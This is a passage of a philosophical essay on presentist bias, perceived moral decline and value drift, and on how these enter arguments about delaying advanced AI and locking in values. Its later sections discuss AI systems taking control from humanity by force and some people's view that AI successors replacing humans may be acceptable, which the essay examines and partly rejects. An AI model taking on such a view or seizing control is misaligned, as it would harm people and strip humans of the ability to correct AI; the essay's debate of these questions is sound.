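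Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay offers another explanation, that people keep judging by the standards they learned as children, as the 75-year-old woman does in the random-walk model. An American born in 1940 might have learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and working hard. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75 to 50 per cent and premarital sex had risen from 20 to 75 per cent. Someone who held to those standards could remember the past accurately and still see moral decline.

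Alexander found that none of the hundred or so questions Mastroianni and Gilbert used to measure actual morality were about sex, marriage, religion, patriotism or hard work. The researchers wanted questions about qualities that nearly all Americans consider moral. When collecting reports of decline, they deliberately excluded topics that had gained or lost moral importance over the years, such as men holding doors for women, and topics on which Americans disagree, such as going to church. These choices make sense for a study of kindness, but they exclude most of the matters on which the values of 1949 and 2019 differ, so we can learn little about value drift from the study.

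In the original study, people rated the present 0.86 points lower than the year they were born, but their ratings of their birth year and of forty years before it differed by only 0.08. If people judged only by the standards of their childhood, they should also rate the earlier period lower, because its values would be foreign to them too. Alexander cites the slight dip in the earliest ratings in his favour, but it was not statistically significant in either study's main analysis. People may know too little about the years before their birth to judge them, in which case both explanations predict little change in ratings for that period. Some respondents may be nostalgic for kindness and others for chastity, and the ratings don't separate the two groups.

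### Judging the young by one's own strengths

Adults have long complained about the young. Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, quote a London minister who complained in 1624 that the young were saucy and scorned their elders. In three studies with 3,458 American adults, they measured a trait in each participant and asked whether children today have more or less of that trait, or of a closely related one, than children did when the participant was a child.

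In the first study, 1,824 people answered questions about authoritarianism, which includes respect for authority. On average they thought that children respect their elders less than they used to, and the more authoritarian participants thought so more strongly. In the second, 134 people took a short vocabulary test. On average they saw no change in children's intelligence, but those who did well on the test tended to think that children were becoming less intelligent. Authoritarianism was unrelated to this belief, so the authoritarian participants weren't simply complaining about everything. In the third, 1,500 people had to pick out 16 real authors from a list of 20 names. The better they did, the more they thought that children no longer enjoy reading, regardless of their politics.

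Protzko and Schooler think that people project their present selves onto the past. In a fourth study, the more people said they enjoyed reading now, the more they remembered their childhood friends enjoying it. But participants who recognised more authors remembered their friends enjoying reading less, once the researchers controlled for how much they said they enjoyed it themselves. This counts against the explanation that bookish people simply had bookish friends. In the fifth study, 1,500 people took the author test and were then told at random that they were in the top or the bottom 15 per cent of the population. Those told they were in the bottom 15 per cent came to think of themselves as less well read and remembered enjoying reading less as children, which in turn made them less inclined to see a decline in today's children. This last effect was tiny, and the researchers accept that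 other causes must be at work.

*When change in the self is mistaken for change in the world*, a 2003 paper by Eibach, Libby and Gilovich, describes an error in its title. Someone who becomes strict about punctuality at forty, for example, will notice more late arrivals. If she has forgotten that lateness didn't bother her at twenty, she may conclude that people have become careless. Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White (2022), in *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self*, asked people how their impressions had changed on 133 traits. Participants reported that they had come to see others more negatively and themselves more positively.

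It is harder to establish whether the complaints about children are false. Intelligence scores in the United States had been rising, so the participants who saw a decline in intelligence were probably wrong. The researchers had no such measure for reading or respect. They argue that people have made the same complaints for 2,500 years, which would imply a steady deterioration over millennia if the complaints were all true. But respect for elders could fall in one century and recover in another, so many of the complaints could have been true when people made them. The authoritarian participants may also have been right that children defer less. If today's children think adults must earn respect, their values have changed, and they disagree with the authoritarians about whether this is a loss.

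Mastroianni and Gilbert also report that people blame moral decline partly on the replacement of older generations by younger ones. Their measure doesn't quite show this, because it compares ratings of people aged 20 to 35 in 2020 with ratings of people aged 80 to 95 in 2005. A participant who thinks the very old are always kinder than the young would appear to see a decline between generations, even if she thinks every generation is equally kind at the same age. Protzko and Schooler avoid this problem by comparing children of different generations.

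### Expecting one's own values to stay the same

Few studies of this kind ask people about the future. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) does, and includes a study of values. Through the website of a French television programme, the researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68, who rated the importance of ten basic values such as success, security and hedonism. Some then reported how they would have rated the values ten years earlier, and others predicted how they would rate them ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was largest among the young but also appeared among people over 50.

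Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that this relies on people's memories and not on data about how much they changed. Quoidbach and colleagues could partly answer this objection for personality, because an American survey had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a statistic where 1 would mean no change, these adults scored 0.52. The French participants' memories implied almost the same figure, 0.51, but their predictions implied 0.65. This suggests that they remembered past change about accurately but predicted too little future change. The researchers made no such check for values.

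The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, which Berreby describes in a post for the website Big Think. Someone can expect to change without knowing how. If she thinks security is as likely to become more important to her as less important, her best guess for ten years' time is her present rating. Quoidbach and colleagues would count her as expecting no change, although she expects a lot. They had anticipated this objection and asked 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person", with the same result. They didn't ask that question about values, so the objection still applies to their findings on values.

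According to the social psychologist Leaf Van Boven, cited by SciTechDaily, people who expect to stay the same themselves don't expect this of others. If he is right, someone may assume that her own values will stay the same while everyone else's change, and judged by her values, most of those changes will look like losses. But Molouki and Bartels (2017) cite research in which people expect many changes for the better in their own lives, so they don't see all change as decline.

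### From a sense of decline to a forecast of values

None of these studies measured what people think later generations will value, or whether they think those values will be worse. Most concern how kind, honest or respectful people are, and a society can change its values without becoming less kind. In case C, religious families come to outnumber secular ones, and after thirty years most young adults put family and faith before personal choice. People might still let strangers go first in a queue as often as before, and then even perfect polls about everyday kindness would show no change.

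The studies give a reason to put little weight on a bare feeling that things are getting worse, because people report that feeling in almost every country and decade that pollsters have covered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that values will be worse in 2060, by a standard she has stated. Suppose also that 95 per cent of people sense decline when values are heading that way, and 85 per cent do when they aren't. Her own sense of decline should then raise her estimate only to 53 per cent. If she sensed none, her estimate should fall to 25 per cent. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Estimating them would require comparing periods in which values had declined by her standard with periods in which they had not.

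The feeling that morals are declining isn't evidence that values are safe, either. Protzko and Schooler say they can't rule out real declines, and Mastroianni and Gilbert's finding that everyday kindness has been stable doesn't imply that a society's commitment to liberty will be. In case B, a dissident who says her country cares less about free speech than it did thirty years ago is right. The censored schoolbooks are better evidence of this than her feeling that people used to be braver, which she would probably have had even without a decline.

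## Where the bias enters arguments about delaying AI

Someone who expects her society's values to get worse has a reason to want advanced AI soon. If the first very powerful systems fix the values of their time, she would rather they fixed the values of today than those of 2060. People usually state only parts of this argument. A reconstruction of the whole has four premises:

1. Advanced AI may lock in the values that prevail when it arrives.
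2. A delay would change which values those are.
3. The later values would be worse.
4. The loss from worse values would outweigh the safety that the delay buys.

People who hold one of these premises often reject another. MacAskill thinks lock-in is possible and Hanson doubts it, while Hendrycks thinks the date of AI matters but does not say later values will be worse. In a March 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a reason to fear a worse outcome after a delay. He does not oppose delay, and he thinks a world able to coordinate well would hold back for several years.

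Whether the loss from delaying AI would outweigh the safety gained depends partly on how likely advanced AI is to cause a disaster and how fast researchers can reduce that risk. People can misjudge both without any presentist bias. But the bias can affect their estimate of the loss, because its size depends on how much worse later values would be.

Suppose someone who wants to lock in today's values measures the loss from delay with the random-walk model's scoring rule. The next generation's values get an expected score of −0.065, so a 25-year delay seems to her a loss of 0.065. People a generation later would count the lock-in she wanted as a loss of exactly the same size. Her figure correctly measures how far apart the two sets of values are. Presentist bias enters when she presents waiting as a loss of that size for everyone, including people not yet born.

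### How much a delay would change

A delay of a few years would barely change prevailing values if they changed only as the old died and the young grew up. Suppose that in case C 40 per cent of all adults put duty first at the start, and that the share among people reaching adulthood rises evenly from 40 to 57 per cent over thirty years. If adulthood lasts sixty years and the same number of people reach it each year, the share among all adults rises by about a tenth of a percentage point in five years and by about four points in thirty. Persuasion or censorship could change values faster, because they also change the minds of people who are already adults.

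However, the values that AI locks in may be those of whoever controls it, and a short delay could change who that is. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. He expects progress to slow during a pause. If halving took sixteen months instead, both times would double. Even so, a five-year pause could change which government or company builds the most powerful systems while the public's values barely changed.

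It is also doubtful that changes in values drive much of history in the long run. When people moved from farms to factory towns, many of their ideas about marriage and children changed afterwards, which suggests that the new way of life caused much of the change. If technology and competition shape values more than the reverse, how people's grandchildren will live is a much better guide to their values than an extrapolation of present opinion. The values that prevailed when AI arrived would then keep changing with the conditions AI created, unless someone used AI to stop them. The date of AI's arrival therefore matters most if lock-in is strong enough to hold values still while everything around them changes.

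### Different values, or no way to correct them

Two people in the country of case C might oppose a thirty-year delay for different reasons. The first says that by the end of it most young adults will put family and faith before personal choice. She is right, but her forecast is a reason against delay only for someone who prefers personal choice, and a devout neighbour could treat it as a reason to wait. The second says that by then a government may have closed the newspapers and courts through which people discover mistakes. He could make this objection whatever he thought of family and faith.

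We can check whether someone's worry is about correction by asking whether it would remain if the government taught something else. Suppose the censors in case B spent their thirty years teaching kindness to animals, as in the exchange of methods between cases A and B. Someone who only disliked the government's promotion of order and loyalty would be content, but someone worried about correction would still object, even if she loved animals, because the censors could be wrong about which animals suffer and nobody would be free to tell them.

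Her objection assumes that any generation, including her own, may be badly wrong. Williams's induction from past errors supports that assumption. A ruler who is certain of his creed will reject it, but to do so he has to claim that his government has no mistakes worth finding, which is much bolder than claiming that his values are good. Someone who says only that the people of 2060 will care about other things gives him nothing to answer except her own preferences.

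Carlsmith's fear about authoritarian governments can rest on the same concern for correction. Democracies might regulate their own AI companies while authoritarian states did not, or an international agreement might give those states time to catch up. Under an agreement, international inspectors would have to judge whether a country's next system was safe before the country could build it, and they might need to see how it worked. If some inspectors came from a rival state, technical secrets would probably leak. Carlsmith thinks that in practice democracies could easily lose some or all of their lead by holding back, although an agreement could in principle stop every country from advancing. In the worst case, an authoritarian state would gain permanent military and economic dominance.

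Even if the Chinese and American publics kept exactly the views they hold today, the values that AI fixed would differ according to who won. The argument is therefore about power, and it supports the premise that later values would be worse only if "later values" means the values of whoever is in control later. It is stronger than a complaint about the young because a permanent dictatorship would leave even its own supporters unable to correct it.

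The concern about authoritarian domination still needs care. Liberals use "authoritarian" for governments they dislike, and a government that dominated the world for ever would be hard to correct even if it began as a democracy. One of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint in AI development is that a single country or coalition would enforce it through overwhelming military power, and he extends this worry to democratic coalitions.

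He also uses a model of a race between two countries to illustrate how much depends on how each side rates the other. If your country builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction and a 50 per cent chance of a world order that your country leads. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and the world order that follows is on average somewhere between the one you want and the one your rival wants.

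Let extinction be worth 0, your own order 1 and your rival's order *v*, and suppose that "somewhere between" means halfway. If your rival holds back, holding back as well is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 to you and rushing is worth 0.5, so holding back is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11. A government that finds its rival's way of life distasteful might put *v* at 0.8, and should then hold back as long as the rival does. To justify rushing while the rival holds back, it would have to think the rival's order almost worthless. If the rival rushes, rushing is better for any *v* up to 1, because it makes your own order more likely, and you value that order at least as much as the rival's. Carlsmith compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best to cooperate if the others will.

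The model includes no method for setting *v*. Each government will give its own order the value 1, so it can give its rival's order a low *v* simply because that order is different. If a government instead sets *v* low because its rival would permanently crush all opposition, a neutral country could examine that reason, and might then ask whether the first government would tolerate opposition itself.

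Delay could also damage the means of correction even if no rival is involved. Researchers can improve AI methods without large, visible data centers, so a government would need very intrusive surveillance to be sure that nobody was doing so. Carlsmith finds this prospect frightening and considers it one of the drawbacks of a strict pause. But he adds that unrestrained AI development also threatens to concentrate power, whether in companies or in governments, and that a slower pace might give people time to prepare better checks on that power. Whether restraint makes a dangerous concentration of power more or less likely depends on the form the restraint takes. An opponent of delay who is worried about correction therefore has to compare the risk of waiting with the risk of going ahead.

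Some supporters of a long delay hope that humanity would use it for a "long reflection", working out what it values before doing anything irreversible. The danger is that a society might instead go through something like China's Cultural Revolution. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched a campaign against old ideas and customs, and students turned on their teachers and on officials. A great many people died before it ended in 1976. The Communist Party condemned it in 1981. That verdict came from a later leadership with its own values and grudges, so it doesn't settle the matter alone. But for ten years, people who pointed out the damage risked prison or worse, and that fact doesn't depend on the values of 1965 or of 1981.

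Suppose that a country goes through one such decade in every century, at an unpredictable time. If AI arrives at a random date, it has a one in ten chance of arriving in a bad decade. If the present decade isn't a bad one, a long delay therefore introduces a risk that AI would not face now. This argument assumes that people can now criticise and replace their rulers, which outsiders can check, but it doesn't depend on favouring present values in general. It also assumes that people in a bad decade would go ahead with AI, although a sensible rule would be to wait until the trouble was over. That rule would help only if somebody outside the movement still had the power to enforce it. China changed course after Mao died and others took over, which a lock-in in 1968 might have prevented.

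### Supporters of delay and the comparison with AI successors

People who want to wait because the next generation will be wiser can be just as biased. A campaigner in case A might want AI to arrive only after thirty years of argument about animals, because by then most people will agree with her. If she calls them wiser only because they will agree, her reasoning is no better than that of a farmer who wants AI now, before most people agree with her. A better reason would be that they will have heard the objections and answered them.

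Many supporters of delay fear above all that AI systems will take control from humanity, and they often argue that a catastrophe which destroys the whole future is far worse than waiting a few decades for progress. Some opponents of delay reply that this argument fits an asteroid much better than it fits AI. An asteroid could end civilisation on Earth, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. To call that a loss of everything valuable, one has to claim that AIs would lead lives worth little or pursue worthless things, and these opponents see no good evidence for either. They think an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than a human one.

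Opponents of delay compare an AI takeover with the ordinary replacement of generations. Everybody now alive will die, and the people who inherit the world will not hold exactly our values. If we accept this from our great-grandchildren, the opponents ask, why should we treat AI successors as a different kind of catastrophe, unless we value the human species as a category? They suggest replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments about AI to see whether the result looks like favouritism. They don't say that it would be fine for everybody to die. They care about the people now alive, and some want AI sooner because they hope it will bring medical advances in time to save them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 analysis of when to build superintelligence, which Carlsmith summarises, also considers only people now alive and sets aside the question of what would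 be best impersonally.

The usual reply is that children resemble their parents because they inherit their genes and grow up in their culture, which transmit values far more reliably than anything developers can yet do with AI. The opponents answer that the comparison should be with the AIs people will actually build, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and not with minds picked at random.

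We can use the random-walk model to see how much this disagreement matters. If an AI's values and ours were unrelated, with each of the 26 numbers equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale for either of us, we would give the AI an expected score of about −17. Ordinary drift, at 0.065 per generation, would take more than six thousand years to lower the score that far, even if we ignore the limits of the scale. If training on human writing left an AI 0.2 away from us on every number, the score would be −1.04, which drift would reach in about 400 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Someone untroubled by the values of her descendants in 2400 could therefore consistently fear the first AI and not the second.

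But these scores only measure distance, while the opponents' main claim is that a civilisation far from ours may be just as good from an impartial point of view. The reply about genes and culture shows that humans have reason, by human standards, to prefer human successors. Opponents could accept this and say it is the favouritism they meant. Supporters of delay have a better answer if AIs turn out not to be conscious, because a world in which nobody feels anything would lack most of what people value in any century, and most utilitarians would agree that it had no value. Whether future AIs will be conscious is unsettled, so an argument that rests on this point needs evidence about it.

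The other important difference is killing. When one generation replaces another, most people die of age or illness, and they have usually chosen to have the children who outlive them. In the takeover that supporters of delay fear, AIs would kill people who wanted to live, or take control from them by force. This would be a terrible wrong even if the AIs then held our values, just as it is wrong for a man to murder his father even if he then runs the family farm exactly as his father did. Since opponents of delay agree that the deaths would be a catastrophe, their comparison concerns only what comes afterwards. It can show that a change of values isn't enough to make a takeover bad, but not that a takeover would be like the passing of a generation.

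Some supporters of delay add that people owe something to those who came before and after them. We inherited laws, debts and institutions from people who expected us to pass them on, and on this view the living have no right to hand the next generation's share to machines. An impartial utilitarian can reject this moral claim, but it doesn't depend on the next generation sharing our values. We could owe the people of case C their inheritance even if we disliked what they would do with it.

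Others go further and call AIs our descendants. Developers train AIs on human texts, so AIs inherit many of our values, perhaps including some respect for ancestors. On this view, we should indulge them as we do other descendants, and expect them to differ from us, disagree with us and eventually win conflicts with us. There is some risk that they will kill us, but supporters of this view don't expect it. These supporters also distrust a pause because regions that blocked big changes have, on average, done badly.

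Calling AIs "descendants" carries assumptions that need separate support. Parents are indulgent partly because they were once children and know roughly what children turn into, and because a child spends many years too weak to do much harm. Even indulgent parents don't let a ten-year-old drive. Someone could accept that AIs are descendants in every sense that matters and still want to delay giving them control. But if AIs are descendants, it is inconsistent to tell the old to accept the values of the young, whatever they are, and refuse AIs the same patience solely because their values will be different. A person who fears that AIs will be violent is not inconsistent in this way, because she would also object to violent grandchildren.

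### Whether the present is better placed to choose

Some people oppose pausing AI because they fear the pause would never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. It seems to her that those who disagree think present society is "so much more agentic" than its future selves that keeping the decision for itself is worth huge sacrifices.

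Grace's remark is about competence. Someone who expects the people of 2060 to share his values might still think them too timid or badly organised to restart a technology they wanted. This doubt resembles presentist bias in one respect, because people can easily assume, without evidence, that the next generation will lack their own generation's good sense. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky likewise denies that people must either gamble on the benefits now or give them up for good.

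History gives some support to the fear that a pause would become permanent. Governments that blocked a big change have often kept it blocked until outside forces broke the ban, and it is hard to find a committee that waited until a change was safe and then allowed it. But Carlsmith doubts that countries could hold back AI for several decades even if they tried, because governments change and may leave an agreement, and many groups could carry on in secret. If he is right, a pause is more likely to end too early than to last forever. He would also prefer a series of steps, each with its own safety test, to a single long stop. That arrangement would set the conditions for continuing development in advance.

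Suppose the people of 2060 could build advanced AI safely and decided not to. Anyone who calls this a failure has to say by what standard. If those people understood the benefits and preferred a different life, a critic would be judging them by her own enthusiasm for technology. If a small group had frightened them into refusing, or had banned discussion of the question, she could object that they never really chose. People who fear a permanent pause could mean either case, but they seldom say which.

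A person could also hold that humanity will never have a better chance than now. She might point out that several of the leading AI companies work in countries with elections and a free press, which may not always be so. Anyone can examine this claim about institutions, and it does not require ranking present values above all others. To oppose a delay, she only has to show that the present is better than the time when AI would probably arrive after the delay, not that it is the best time there will ever be. But she should be suspicious of reasons that people would have found convincing at almost any date. The mother of 1900, for example, could also have said that her country still had sound institutions and that nobody knew how long they would last.

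### What follows for locking in present values at once

The reasons that would persuade a neutral listener to fear later values also count against locking in present values as soon as possible to prevent a decline. Someone who fears a future regime because nobody could correct it has the same reason to fear a permanent regime that starts today. Even if today's values are better than the future regime's, locking them in would preserve the mistakes that Williams's arguments lead us to expect in them.

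Someone who wants immediate lock-in only because later people will care about other things has a motive that every earlier generation shared, including that of the mother of 1900. Whether it is legitimate to favor one's own values just because they are one's own is a separate question. But someone with no other reason can't tell a government that it must act for everyone's sake, because her grandchildren would make the same case for their own values.

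She can recommend to people who disagree with her that AI be built, sooner or later, in a way that lets later generations change course. Carlsmith suggests that any international body controlling AI could have several independent overseers and rules that expire unless governments renew them, much like the sunset clauses that Williams favours. Such rules would suit both someone who wanted AI next year and someone who wanted to wait until 2050. They would also make the date less important, since the values of the first people to hold advanced AI would no longer be final.

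Even rules like these might need some protection from change. In case C, they would let the new majority put family and faith at the centre of public life, even if the secular minority regretted it. But suppose the majority then voted to abolish elections, on the grounds that a godly country should not have to argue about its duties. Rules that allowed this would fail to keep correction possible, but if the rules forbade it for ever, the people who wrote them would have locked in one of their own values.

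## Whether preferring one's own values is a mistake

Someone who wants AI to lock in today's values because later people will care about other things can't give her grandchildren a reason for doing so. She may reply that she doesn't need one, because everybody has to judge by some values, hers are the only ones she has, and part of valuing a thing is wanting it to last. Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about a stranger's, and she may ask why a generation shouldn't favor its own ideals in the same way.

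### Judging by some values or by none

In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson argues that people should be ready to replace their values, because they picked them up hastily from parents, films and whatever else was around. The philosopher Agnes Callard replies that people can criticise one value only by relying on another. If she loves buying dresses but also wants space in her bedroom, she has to consult something else she cares about to decide which should give way. Even someone who drops a value because it is inconsistent with the rest must value consistency. Hanson answers that the same is true of beliefs, since anyone who questions one belief holds others fixed in the meantime. Callard thinks beliefs are different because we can ask whether they are true, and she doesn't think we can test our values that way.

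On either view, people can't assess their grandchildren's values without using some of their own, so doing that can't be the mistake. A rule against it would forbid praising future generations' values as well as condemning them, and would prevent anyone from calling the censorship in case B a loss.

Some people who discuss value drift online go further and argue that "our values" refers to a fixed standard, which doesn't change when people's values do. Suppose someone offers a father a pill that would make him stop loving his daughter and feel perfectly content about it. He would refuse, because he wants her to do well, and his contentment wouldn't give him that. Likewise, a woman who values free speech wants people to speak freely in 2100. If they can't, she hasn't got what she wanted, even if they don't miss it. On this argument, their approval of their own values gives her no reason to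 share it, and it doesn't matter whether the change is sudden or gradual, although a gradual change feels more like a change of mind.

How much change a person should resist still depends on what her standard includes. A farmer in case A may dislike his neighbours' new concern for animals but think that a country's people should settle such questions by arguing about them. Part of what happened was then good by his own fixed standard. The more he values his neighbours' freedom to make up their own minds, the less reason he has to resist the change.

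### Attachment to what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen was a Marxist, and he didn't mean a party's programme by conservatism. Suppose a town has an old theatre worth 5 units. It can keep the theatre and add a hall worth 5, or demolish the theatre and build a hall worth 10. Both options total 10 units, so someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent. Cohen thinks everyone sane would regret losing the theatre. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, rather than only for the amount of value in it.

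The bias Cohen defends supports keeping theatres and festivals more directly than it supports keeping values, and every generation can appeal to it. After thirty years of case C, the devout majority will have its own feast days and family customs, and the bias will then favour those. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given and shouldn't try to shape everything. That idea is hard to reconcile with a plan to settle what everyone born after 2040 will care about.

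Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates three ways to justify the intuition about the theatre. One could appeal to the fact that the thing exists, to people's attitudes towards it, or to how the thing itself fares. He finds problems with the first two and prefers the last. A reason that rests on our attitudes would not apply to successors who lack them. Cohen also doesn't say how much weight the bias should have, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how far practice should honour it when it conflicts with other truths. His argument therefore doesn't settle how much safety a society should give up to protect its present values.

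Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, traces concern for the future to a disposition to preserve what we value. He gives four kinds of reason for wanting humanity to survive and flourish. Many people's projects depend on others coming after them, and many people love humanity. Much else that they value, such as singing, friendship and jokes, would end if humanity did. Present and future people also depend on one another, which gives them a kind of reciprocal relationship. In the lectures that became the book, he distinguished valuing a thing from merely believing it valuable. Someone may think all antique rugs are worth preserving and still have a special reason to look after the one that has been in her family for generations. She can't be attached in this way to things that don't exist yet, so he sees nothing irrational in preferring things that do.

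He doesn't conclude that values should stay the same. He says people are always inventing new ways to live, so anyone who cares about humanity's future has to care about keeping it open-ended. Someone who shares his view could want music to continue for a thousand years without having an opinion on how it should sound.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves is unconvinced that Scheffler's argument improves on the utilitarian case for caring about future people. In her review of his book, she writes that he shows future generations already matter to us, which may only replace the original question with "why love humanity?". Her objection also limits the defence of partiality, because someone in 2100 could accept Scheffler's whole description of our attachments and still see no reason to preserve what we were attached to.

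### Hanson's case for accepting change

Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that our descendants were never going to share our values, with or without AI. Human cultures are very flexible, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He also thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that progress happened partly because they didn't. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

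He makes this point to Callard in Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*. The ancients would have been horrified by our attitudes to religion, ancestors and war, so we should expect our descendants to horrify us. His most dramatic example is the move from foraging to farming, which by the usual measures made individual lives worse, bringing poorer food, more disease, longer hours and slavery. Foragers who could foresee farming but nothing after it would have had good reason to refuse it. He also describes how students respond to the transporter in *Star Trek*, which takes a traveller apart and builds a copy elsewhere. About half say that the person who comes out will be them, but when they imagine having just stepped out, all of them say that the person who went in was them. Callard finds the difference reasonable, because people looking back know more.

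However, the examples rely on our approval of how things turned out. We are glad that the foragers didn't refuse, but in the random-walk model every generation is glad that its ancestors failed to keep their values, whichever way those values drifted. Hanson half concedes this when he tells Callard that our gains are gains from our point of view. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes of values usually end a fight between factions, that the winners celebrate, and that it is unclear how far to trust them. By then he was worried about drift himself, and according to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, his writing had become darker after years of optimism.

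The fact that values have always changed also doesn't mean that nobody should resist the next change. Infectious diseases had always killed children before vaccines, and that was no argument against vaccines. If Hanson is right that human values would drift a very long way even without AI, someone who cares about the outcome might conclude that people should control the future more.

Hanson's better argument is about fairness. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace asks Hanson whether people should try to reduce the risk that their descendants will forget what matters now. Hanson replies that this seems neither feasible nor fair. We chose what to become, he says, so our descendants should be able to choose too. He adds that it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like. Hanson accepts that parents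 raise children to be like themselves and also let them choose some things, and he treats the balance as a trade-off, so he isn't saying that earlier people had no right to interfere.

Hanson also doubts that people know what they want to preserve. Someone might accept losing a song as long as hip hop survives, or losing hip hop as long as there is music, or even losing music if people enjoy something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. She could have added that this reason doesn't depend on knowing exactly where to stop, just as someone can want to preserve the Alps without knowing exactly where a hill becomes a mountain.

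In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson argues that favouring one's own generation makes little evolutionary sense because, unlike favouring one's family, it spreads neither one's genes nor one's ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that he can't learn from evolution which partialities he should have. He also separates wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to survive, and expects many more people to accept the second. Scheffler's and Cohen's reasons fit that distinction well, since they could justify a secular minority in case C in keeping its schools and books but give much weaker support to its ruling everyone else for ever.

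### What kind of claim "worse" is

Whether someone makes a mistake by calling later values worse depends on what moral judgments are. Suppose first that some moral truths hold whatever anyone believes. The values of 2100 are then worse than ours if they lie further from those truths. Calling them worse merely because they differ from ours is bad reasoning, even if the conclusion is correct. But someone with good evidence for the conclusion has a claim on her successors, whether or not they admit it, and Hanson's history makes no difference to that claim. Partiality could still be legitimate, because the moral truths might allow people to favour what they are attached to. They might also require that each generation be free to choose.

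On a second account, moral judgments express the judge's attitudes, much as cheering expresses support for a team. Someone who calls the values of 2100 worse is then mistaken only if she has her facts wrong, contradicts herself or presents her attitude as something any neutral person must accept. She can even condemn cruelty in a future where she has come to enjoy it, because her judgment expresses the attitude she has now. But she can persuade successors who don't share that attitude only by appealing to something they also care about. Hanson's appeal to fairness has the same limit, though it may persuade more people, because few like the idea of their ancestors having decided everything for them.

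If morality is relative to a society, whether preferring one's own values is a mistake depends on which society sets the standard. If the speaker's society sets it, her claim that people in 2100 have worse values is true, but it gives them no reason to change, and they can truthfully say the same of her values. If the society being judged sets it, she makes an error when she applies her own society's code to 2100, just as a French driver would if he said that the British break the law by driving on the left.

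Relativism doesn't give us a reason to leave other societies alone, though people often treat it as one. If a society's code permits it to shape the future, then doing so is right by that code. A rule that no generation may bind another would have to hold for all generations, and relativists deny that any moral rule does.

So she may be entirely correct, on the second account or on the speaker's version of relativism, and still have no justification to offer the people whose lives she is settling. Ordinarily, they could overrule her later. Lock-in would prevent that, so if she cares about their having a say, she has a reason to count their values while the choice is still open.

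### Giving successors part of the weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes a middle position for individuals in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In one of his examples, a woman is choosing between training as a police officer and as a conservation officer, and she knows that the job will change how much she values conformity. Pettigrew argues that she should choose using a weighted average of the values she has at different times, including future ones. The same averaging can be applied across generations, but successors are other people, and some of a person's reasons to care about her own future self may not apply to them.

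Suppose that the present generation rates future X at 10 and future Y at 4, while its successors rate X at 5 and Y at 9. If the present has weight *w* and the successors have the rest, the totals are:

- X: 10*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 5*w*
- Y: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

The two futures tie at 7 when *w* is 0.4, and X scores higher only if the present generation has more weight than that. With equal weights, X scores higher by 7.5 to 6.5, because the present generation prefers X by 6 points and its successors prefer the other future by only 4.

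The arithmetic does not determine *w*. If four later generations share the successors' ratings and each of the five generations counts equally, the present has a weight of 0.2, and Y wins by 8 to 6. Someone who cares only about her own values can set *w* at 1, and the method cannot show that she is wrong. Anyone else who chooses X here has to think that her own generation deserves at least two fifths of the weight.

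The ratings also need a common scale, and people who haven't been born can't help set one. If the successors express the same preferences in units half the size, their ratings become 10 and 18. X then needs a weight above 0.57 to win, and with equal weights Y wins 11 to 10, though nobody's preferences have changed. One remedy is to give each generation's favourite future a 1 and its least favourite a 0. With only two futures, that always puts the threshold at 0.5 and discards information about how strongly each side feels. A better remedy is to match the scales on something both generations care about equally, such as a year of severe pain, though it is hard to check that they do care equally.

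The other difficulty is that the choice may determine who the successors are and what they value. Suppose the people who would live in X would rate X at 9, and those who would live in Y would rate Y at 9. One answer, which fits Pettigrew's treatment of changing selves, is to rate each future by the values of the people living in it. The successors' ratings then cancel out, and present people's preference decides the matter, however little weight it has, as long as it has some. If each successor counted separately, birth rates would also affect the result, and in case C the devout would gain influence simply by having more children.

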